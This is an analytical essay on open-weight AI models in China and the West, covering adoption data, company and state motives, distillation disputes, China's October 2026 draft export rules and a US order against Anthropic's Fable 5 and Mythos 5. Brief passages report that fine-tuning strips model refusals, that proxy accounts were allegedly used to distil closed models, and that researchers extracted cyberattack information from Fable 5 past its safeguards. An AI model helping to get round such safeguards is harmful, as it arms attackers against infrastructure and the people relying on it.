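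Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, but Nemotron 3 Ultra is far behind the best models. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Amazon reports a score of 3.7 per cent for it, against 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Smaller American companies publish open-weight models too. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, a start-up, began releasing versions of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026. Another start-up, Reflection, introduced its first model, Beam, in October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged that Beam and Muse Spark Open together had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Excluding those two, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one.

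Mistral remains the main European publisher of open-weight models. It announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 without releasing its weights, but by 1 December Amazon was listing it among the open-weight models, with a score of 59.1 per cent on DeepSWE.

The United Arab Emirates is a second closed state whose government has published open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, published Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was one of the largest models anyone could download, and has since published smaller ones. Falcon models no longer add much to what people can already get. None appears in the December 2025 top 25 or among the eight open-weight models in Amazon's comparison a year later.

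### What the adoption figures measure

Nobody can count the people who run private copies of open-weight models, so the usual substitute is downloads from Hugging Face. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of these downloads and American developers for 15.8 per cent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Download counts are a crude measure of use, because an automated system that fetches the same file every night is counted hundreds of times a year, and a bank that copies one download to a thousand computers is counted only once.

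Counts of derivatives, the models people build from other models, are better evidence of what developers choose to work with. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, including fine-tuned models, had a Chinese base. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives there. Many of these may have no users besides the person who uploaded them.

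*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured use in science by searching the full text of 21 million papers for models that researchers had used, excluding those only mentioned or used to help with writing. Of the 16,125 papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22.0 per cent used Qwen, 8.6 per cent Llama, 3.0 per cent DeepSeek, 0.8 per cent Mistral and 0.7 per cent gpt-oss. OpenAI's closed GPT models led with 44.2 per cent. After adjustment for other differences between papers, 37.1 per cent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. Chinese scientists therefore account for much of Qwen's lead over other open-weight models, and worldwide figures overstate how far scientists elsewhere have switched to Chinese models.

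Companies' use of Chinese models is harder to observe. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months in 2026 investigating American firms' use of these models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. They concluded that the use is widespread and that much of it is hard to track. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at American companies do write about using the Chinese models in their papers, so the models may be missing from patents more because of lawyers' caution than because engineers don't use them.

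### What the companies gain

In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, explained why the company publishes its models. He said its flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds when they saw from R1 that a developer could become famous by publishing and still earn money from paid access and partnerships. Li also said that American customers would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so Z.ai could not have entered the American market without publishing.

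Chinese companies may publish their models' weights partly because foreigners distrust closed states. A customer in Ohio can run GLM-5.3 without trusting Z.ai's servers or the government that Z.ai answers to. A French AI developer would feel less of this pressure to publish.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes Qwen as a funnel for Alibaba's cloud business, because companies adopt the free model and then rent computers from Alibaba Cloud to run it. Moonshot has no cloud business on that scale and relies more on its licence, which requires large businesses to negotiate a separate agreement if they want to sell access to Kimi K3. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release.

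Licences loosened before they tightened. In 2024 Alibaba limited some of its Qwen2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Qwen3 and R1 came out in 2025 with almost no restrictions. Kimi K3's clause is a return to tighter terms, and the House committees interpret such terms as the start of a phase in which Chinese companies profit from the dependence they have created. A simpler explanation is that the companies need the money. In late 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure whether publishing models would make money at all.

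### What the state gains

Commercial motives explain why a company would want to publish, but not why a government that censors search results and social media allows it.

Cheung and Wang start with China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which he thinks puts it two years behind. The measured lag of finished models is a few months, so he must either mean something broader than test scores or be too pessimistic. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world improve it at their own expense. They also run it on their own chips, which matters to a company that doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

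Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this motive on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, copies that programmers make of someone else's project to work on it. Around major American policy events, such as new export controls on chips, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. They treat this as an association and do not claim to have proved a cause. Forking a project is also different from publishing a model. China promoted open software well before the chip controls began in earnest in 2022, for instance in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

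Published models may also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software suits Nvidia's chips, and Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Once the weights are public, any chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to a model that many people use. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips on the day it came out. But they presumably had the model before then, so DeepSeek could have helped them without publishing anything. Publication also adds customers who want to run the model and may buy chips that run it well. That advantage is limited so far, because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

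A further motive is influence in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries joined China in founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the accompanying conference. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that accept Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

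Sharma compares the strategy with Huawei's sale of telephone networks to poorer countries on cheap state credit. In her account, dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model, and from needing the next release. The weights themselves create little dependence, because a country can keep its copy forever. She thinks this dependence is shallow for now, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" service in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

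Chinese scholars also present open weights as protection against foreign suppliers. Like a hospital, a government office that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data private and cannot have the model withdrawn, so it can use the model on classified material. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues.

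This gives the Chinese state a good reason to want the weights but only a weak reason to have them released publicly, since Beijing could order DeepSeek to hand copies to ministries, banks and the army while the rest of the world paid for access. The argument is much stronger for a country such as Singapore, which built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for its national AI programme and cannot give Alibaba orders.

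These benefits would matter less if Beijing thought open models were very dangerous. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the models changes little, because most people lack the computers to run the biggest ones on a scale that threatens China, and the one actor that has them, the United States, already has better models. The engineer's company profits from this conclusion. The argument also concerns threats to the state more than crimes against its citizens, and a fraudster or hacker can rent enough hardware for a weekend.

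Sources disagree about how much of this the state planned. The House committees describe open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and money. Meinhardt and colleagues found a looser connection to the state. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support, and its founder met Premier Li Qiang only after V3 had made the company well known. Most of the government's help has been indirect, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure. Z.ai has taken money from state bodies, so the committees' description fits it better. Most likely, the government backed a practice that some of its companies had already made successful, so it could also withdraw its backing if the drawbacks grew. Officials have already discussed limits on the most advanced models with the companies.

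### The Chinese companies that hold back

Chinese companies do not publish all their models either. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, although it has published others. Alibaba long published most of its Qwen models but reserved the largest, called Max, for paying customers. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

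In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It was the first Max model whose weights the company put on Hugging Face, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. But on 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, and promised to publish only smaller models from the same generation.

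Baidu, by contrast, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this change to competition from rivals that were already giving their models away.

### Do followers publish and leaders withhold?

These reversals suggest an explanation that does not depend on the political system. A developer can charge for private access only what customers will pay to use its model instead of the best free one. That may be a lot if nobody has published anything as good. If a rival has already published an equal model, it is close to nothing, and the developer may as well publish too, for the recognition. If this is right, developers would keep their weights private when they lead and publish them when they are behind. Companies with large cloud businesses would also keep their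 weights private, because they can sell access to a closed model through the cloud they already run.

The first part fits many of the cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models and keep them closed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted only four substantial sellers of closed models and described a far more crowded field of open ones that is always catching up. Meta published Llama when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and now withholds its best model. Z.ai and Baidu switched to publishing their models after customers saw from R1 how much they could get for free.

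Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't fit well with the idea that companies are tempted to keep their weights when their models are close to the front. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. Moonshot published the weights twelve days later. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, although that model had less to protect, having come first in four of the 16 test results that Alibaba itself published.

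Alibaba's cloud business could explain that, but it did not stop Alibaba from publishing in August, and Amazon, which sells far more cloud computing, has just published Ergo. The second part of the explanation is therefore the weaker one. A free model can help a company sell something else, and Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. Nvidia has an even clearer reason to publish, because it wants people everywhere to run AI on its hardware. Sharma says the strategy "follows incentives, not flags". A cloud business gives a company reasons both to publish and to withhold, so we can't tell from the business alone which the company will do.

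The political explanation is no better, as the following table shows. The table sorts developers by what they did with a leading model of their own. Meta and Alibaba each appear twice because they changed their approach.

| | Published a leading model | Kept its leading model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open political system | Meta in 2024 (Llama 3.1), Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection, Mistral | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta in October 2026 (Muse Wonder) |
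| Closed political system | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba in August 2026 (Qwen3.8-Max), the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute | ByteDance, Alibaba in November 2026 (Qwen4-Max) |

Every cell has at least one example, which refutes any claim that closed states always withhold models or that open ones always publish them. China's political system was the same in August and November 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why Alibaba published one Max model and withheld the next. Nor can the US political system by itself explain why Meta changed course.

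The table can't show that political systems make no difference. Nearly all the closed-state entries come from one country, whose companies watch and copy one another, so the three Chinese publishers aren't independent evidence. Chinese companies are also behind largely because they lack chips, partly because the United States restricts exports to a rival with a different political system. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of being Chinese from the effects of being behind. A real test would require a closed state that led the world in AI, which has never existed.

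The two explanations make different predictions. If Chinese companies publish because they are behind, they should start to withhold their models as they catch up, whatever Beijing wants. Qwen4-Max could be the first sign of that, or just the result of an argument between Alibaba's managers and engineers.

### Distillation

Many American officials think distillation explains how companies with so few chips stay so close behind. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, but the worked examples save it much of the costly trial and error that went into teaching the first model to produce good answers.

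Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen and Meta Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and published them alongside R1. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's closed model in violation of its terms of use.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee make the broadest version of this allegation. They write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect outputs from American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way, and add that some American firms help supply the training data. The White House makes the same charge in a specific case, accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's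 Fable.

DeepSeek has denied the claim about R1. When its researchers published their work on the model in *Nature* in 2025, they told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had been trained on a great deal of web text, which by then included plenty written by AI. Training on that text would be a sort of distillation, but hardly a deliberate one, and American developers train on the same web.

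The allegation contains three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first, that people connected with Chinese developers collected outputs on a large scale, is the best supported. American companies can see suspicious accounts in their own records, although the public can't verify most of this evidence. The second, that particular Chinese models learned from those outputs, is harder to establish from outside because the developers don't publish their training data. The third, that distillation accounts for much of China's progress, has the weakest support. To test it, someone would have to train the same model with and without those outputs and compare the results, and no one outside the Chinese companies can do that.

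There are also reasons to doubt the third claim. Chinese developers have published original technical work, including DeepSeek's efficient design for models that use only part of their parameters at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score above GPT-6 Astra's counts against the view that Chinese models are mere copies, though a model distilled from several others and then trained further could outscore one of them. Distillation would produce a steady lag of a few months, since nobody can copy a model before it exists, but a shortage of chips would also produce a lag. The committees consulted American frontier developers, who compete with the Chinese ones.

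If distillation plays even a modest role, keeping a model's weights private gives a developer less control over the model's abilities than it might seem. Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic teach their closed models could reach the public a few months later, without their safeguards, in a model openly released by a Chinese company. How soon that happens would depend partly on how well American companies can tell real customers from fraudulent ones.

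## Can a closed political system stop its developers from publishing weights?

China is the only closed state whose developers publish leading models, so the question is largely about China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the Stanford scholar Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop a release, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have blocked these models and didn't. This inference holds only if officials knew what the models could do before the weights were public. They at least had the chance to know with Kimi K3, because the British and American institutes published their test results four days before Moonshot published the weights.

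### What Beijing has stopped

In the clearest recent use of state power over a Chinese AI company, Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus even though the start-up had already moved to Singapore. The case did not concern weights. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026, the state planning commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

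The government also controls what AI products may do. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, introduced rules for services that imitate human personalities to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance told users of its Doubao app that it would switch off customised agents that day, and Alibaba's Qwen app began switching off its own on 10 July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and its users protested at losing their chat histories.

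If a government can get the country's largest technology companies to withdraw popular features before a rule takes effect, it can surely tell a start-up not to publish its weights. But in both cases Beijing could still act late. It blocked the Manus deal four months after the announcement, and a company can switch off a chatbot at any time. Published weights cannot be recalled, so officials who want to control release have to hear about a model before its developer publishes it.

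China has no general AI law that would give them this notice. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A new article in an existing law requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

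### From a court roundtable to Xi's speech

By the spring of 2026, Chinese legal scholars were discussing how to fill the gap. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable in May, which Cheung and Wang describe. Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where published weights go. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control:

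- For basic and general-purpose technology, developers would file a notice with the regulator.
- For strategic and frontier technology, they would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or would be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's scheme depends on where officials draw the lines between "general-purpose", "frontier" and "core". Another scholar, Huang Li, has made a more concrete proposal for a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the vulnerability criterion would have barred the publication of GLM-5.3 and probably every other model that is good at programming.

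Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry had been leading closed-door discussions with developers since June about foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that regulators were also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

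Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This would matter most if Beijing started keeping models closed, because an employee or a foreign spy could still copy unpublished weights.

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, while these talks were going on. He offered four views on AI development. The first praised openness and the second called for "security and controllability". He ended by asking for better measures to guard against loss of control, and CNAS also quotes his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Webster thinks some foreign observers read too much into one line when they took Xi's call to encourage open source as proof that China had decided to keep publishing, whatever the risks.

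The words about open source were not new either. Webster traces them to a 2017 government plan, where they referred to sharing software and technical advances in general. He also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that Chinese officials use "loss of control" to mean more than an AI system escaping its operators. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. His reading fits the record better than the view that Xi had settled the matter, since the Commerce Ministry kept working on restrictions for another three months.

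Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after Xi's speech. On the day of the speech, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model this capable to be released with open weights.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

In August the Chinese company Z.ai itself decided to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. It gave vetted partners two weeks to test the model and published the weights on 28 August.

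Webster had noted earlier that month that companies might decide for themselves that some models aren't safe to publish. Z.ai had recently attended the Commerce Ministry's meetings, so it is hard to say how voluntary its caution was. A company in an open state can also hold back a model, as Anthropic had already done in April by restricting Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The delay is therefore poor evidence that closed states have any special power to stop developers from publishing weights.

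The delay also lasted only two weeks, which is enough time to warn partners about some flaws but not enough for a hospital or a power company to repair its systems. Anthropic's later tests showed that the delay did not produce strong safeguards either.

### The draft export rules of October 2026

The ministry's talks led to a public proposal on 16 October, when the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 are in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, which means companies could export them with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment.

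A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions, which 荣 lists:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it would qualify by ability because 荣 ranks it in the top ten.

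The compute condition is harder to meet than it may look. A common rough estimate of the arithmetic in a model's main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text.

Many very large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model that has 3 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations for training. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, although the model is well over the size limit. Chinese companies are short of chips and have good reason to build models this way, so size and ranking will probably decide more cases than compute.

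The ranking condition changes as new models are released. A developer can keep a model under 2 trillion parameters, but can't know in advance how good a model must be to rank tenth in the world. Whether a model meets the condition also depends on which ranking officials use.

Some models would be controlled regardless of these numbers. The ministries would prohibit the export of any model trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of any trained on its "important data", two categories the state regards as sensitive. They would also restrict agents with capabilities such as reliably splitting a job into 20 or more steps, and prohibit the export of high-performing agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

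News of the thresholds caused alarm abroad. CNAS described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reported anxiety that Beijing might cut off tools that many start-ups and research institutes depended on. But the draft would not end large open releases. The announcement excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. For future releases, a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences, which exporters would receive more or less on filing, in a statement carried by the state broadcaster as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026). The business magazine Caixin's report on the first evening, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026), opened with both points.

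| What a company does with a restricted large model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence needed |
| Offers a light version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the rules |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
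| Installs the model on other companies' computers abroad | Ordinary export licence |

The treatment of paid access suggests that the ministries are more worried about losing technology than about what foreigners do with it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise presented the draft as part of the competition with Washington. But the spokesperson also mentioned misuse, giving the example of AI that generates malicious code, which non-state groups could use against infrastructure, defence and government systems.

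Only one part of the draft could still stop an open release. It prohibits the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts the export of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. A company cannot export prohibited technology under any licence, as the lawyer Liu Hongmei explained in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. GLM-5.3 is a general model, but it can write attack code. If officials applied the prohibition to such models, the promise of an automatic licence would not help the next one. If they applied it only to tools built to write malicious code, developers could keep releasing general models with the same ability. Liu and a colleague took part in the discussions of the draft, and the post reports that the main interest now is whether clearer guidance will follow.

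From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register first. This covers selling ownership of the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. When they register, they have to state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. These requirements suit a sale better than the publication of weights, which anyone with an internet connection can download.

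Registration has not been much of an obstacle. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would easily meet the ranking condition because it had launched in second place on Artificial Analysis's main index.

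The companies also helped shape the draft. Officials began consulting research institutes, industry bodies and leading developers in the first half of 2026, and the lawyers told 玉渊谭天 that the published text reflected many of the companies' requests. The final catalogue may differ from the draft. The ministry has said it will keep revising the list as technology advances.

An automatic licence is little burden to a developer, but it would give officials a formal step before publication that they could turn into a real review without building a new system. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times article that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow but isn't doing so. The third premise, that closed political systems can stop publication and do, is therefore half right about China, because Beijing has that power but by early December had let developers publish one leading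 model after another.

### What might make Beijing restrict releases?

In an article published two months before the draft, Webster offers four hypotheses about why Beijing had not restricted open weights and what might lead it to do so. They concern dissent, cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and the warning China gets from being behind in AI.

Webster doubts the view, common among foreigners, that the Communist Party will eventually fear what dissidents could do with a private model. Officials believe they have the domestic internet under control, and a dissident who used AI to write appeals would still have to reach people on platforms that check identities and monitor what users say. He adds that Chinese models are trained with political limits, and that the best ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

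These last two points are weaker than the rest. Fine-tuning can remove trained political limits, as it can other refusals, and a model that runs on an ordinary desktop computer can write a good pamphlet. But the argument holds without them, because dissidents in China have more trouble reaching an audience than producing text. The release record also supports Webster. Models good enough to write propaganda have been public for years, and Beijing has encouraged their publication.

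Webster considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks will lead Beijing to restrict open releases. He asked what Beijing would do if an open model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, since criminals could use it against Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid. Eleven days later, Beijing allowed the release of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. Seven weeks after that, the Commerce Ministry singled out hacking among possible misuses when it explained the draft. So officials take the danger seriously, but have not yet thought it reason enough to give up open releases.

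He suggests they might go on thinking so because China's computers were already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, which have other tools. A model also needs a skilled user with a lot of computing power, as Anthropic had when it used Mythos to find old flaws. On this account, Beijing would worry about a group that has the skill, the computers and the wish to attack China, and lacks only a better model. Such groups may be rare. But the argument gets weaker as models take over more of the work, because the user then needs less skill.

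Webster thinks that a demonstration involving biological or chemical weapons, even one confined to a laboratory, could alarm China's leaders enough to bring new controls. Without banning open weights, they could require developers to leave dangerous material out of training or to train models to refuse dangerous requests, although refusals would protect Beijing very little once the weights were public.

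The ministries take a different approach in the October draft, which would prohibit, on biosecurity grounds, the export of certain technologies for handling disease-causing microbes. The draft lists these technologies under biomedicine, not AI. The ban would protect against the transfer of laboratory methods, whatever models people have. The leadership has not faced a demonstration of the kind Webster describes, so his hypothesis remains a reasonable guess.

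His final hypothesis is that Beijing can safely wait before acting. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, the Americans should encounter any extraordinary dangers first, including misaligned behaviour and loss of control. Chinese officials could then block the next Chinese releases, or allow them with specific precautions copied from the Americans.

Mythos is a fair test of this idea. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of a model with part of that ability at the end of August. Beijing had more than four months' warning, but its draft rules came out in October, after the weights. An informal order could have been much quicker, since ministries began investigating the Manus deal in less than two weeks. The warning was therefore long enough for officials to stop a particular release, but not to write a general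 rule.

The warning time may also shrink. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models. A follower also learns only about dangers that appear in American models and that American companies disclose. If a Chinese developer took the lead, or reached a dangerous ability by a different route, Beijing would get no such warning.

### Will Beijing have to close its best models?

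CNAS argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because each release could spread powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control. Allowing only safe models to be released would not solve the problem, since nobody has a reliable way to measure dangerous abilities. If officials mistakenly classified a dangerous model as safe, people anywhere could adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

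The point about measurement is hard to rebut. The draft bases its thresholds on parameter count and amount of computation, which are poor measures of whether a model can hack into a bank. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but it may well be under the size limit if it is similar in size to GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was well over the limit and much worse at exploiting security flaws. Ranking models by general ability would not reliably separate the two either.

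Beijing will not necessarily have to stop developers from publishing weights. Governments accept risks for benefits they value, and open weights bring the Chinese government influence, foreign users and help for its chipmakers. Webster is also suspicious of the question. He recalls a professor who compared American scholars' perpetual wait for China to become a democracy to waiting for Godot, and he suspects that the wait for a ban on open models may be similar.

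If a ban comes, it will probably be partial. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to block the most advanced releases while still allowing others. Chen proposed roughly the same thing in May. Beijing would then have to judge each new model before its developer published it.

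## Can an open political system stop the release or use of open weights?

Beijing can stop its developers from publishing weights but seldom does. The second premise holds that open political systems cannot stop people from publishing or acquiring weights. A government may fail to stop something because its laws forbid it to act, because it prefers not to act, or because it expects action to achieve nothing. Only the first reason would be unique to open political systems, since a dictatorship can also value open models or find that a ban does little good.

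### Why American export controls exempted published weights

The United States limits the spread of technology mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a listed item abroad or shares listed technology with a foreign national. The Export Control Reform Act provides these powers, and Cremean (2026) treats it as central to the problem of balancing innovation, technological advantage and security in AI.

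In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department extended the controls to model weights. Its "diffusion rule" mainly rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the number that later appeared in China's draft. The rule exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it therefore covered only a narrow class of models and did not restrict most open development.

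One reason is that export regulations don't cover most information that anyone can freely obtain. Requiring a licence to send someone in Germany a file that people there can already download would protect nothing. Another reason is that the department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones. The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one. If a Chinese company had published a strong model, American companies could have exported the weights of weaker closed models without a licence.

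Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before the licence requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw them and issue a replacement later. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models, which it said had geostrategic value. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe governments from Brussels to Beijing as promoting open AI.

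Washington may still have been able to control publication. The exemption for public information comes largely from regulation, and the government has set it aside before. In 1996 President Clinton ordered that encryption software be controlled because of what it does, regardless of the information it contains, and the Commerce Department then required licences even for publicly available source code.

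### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against a closed model within three days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, but has more safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model.

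The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

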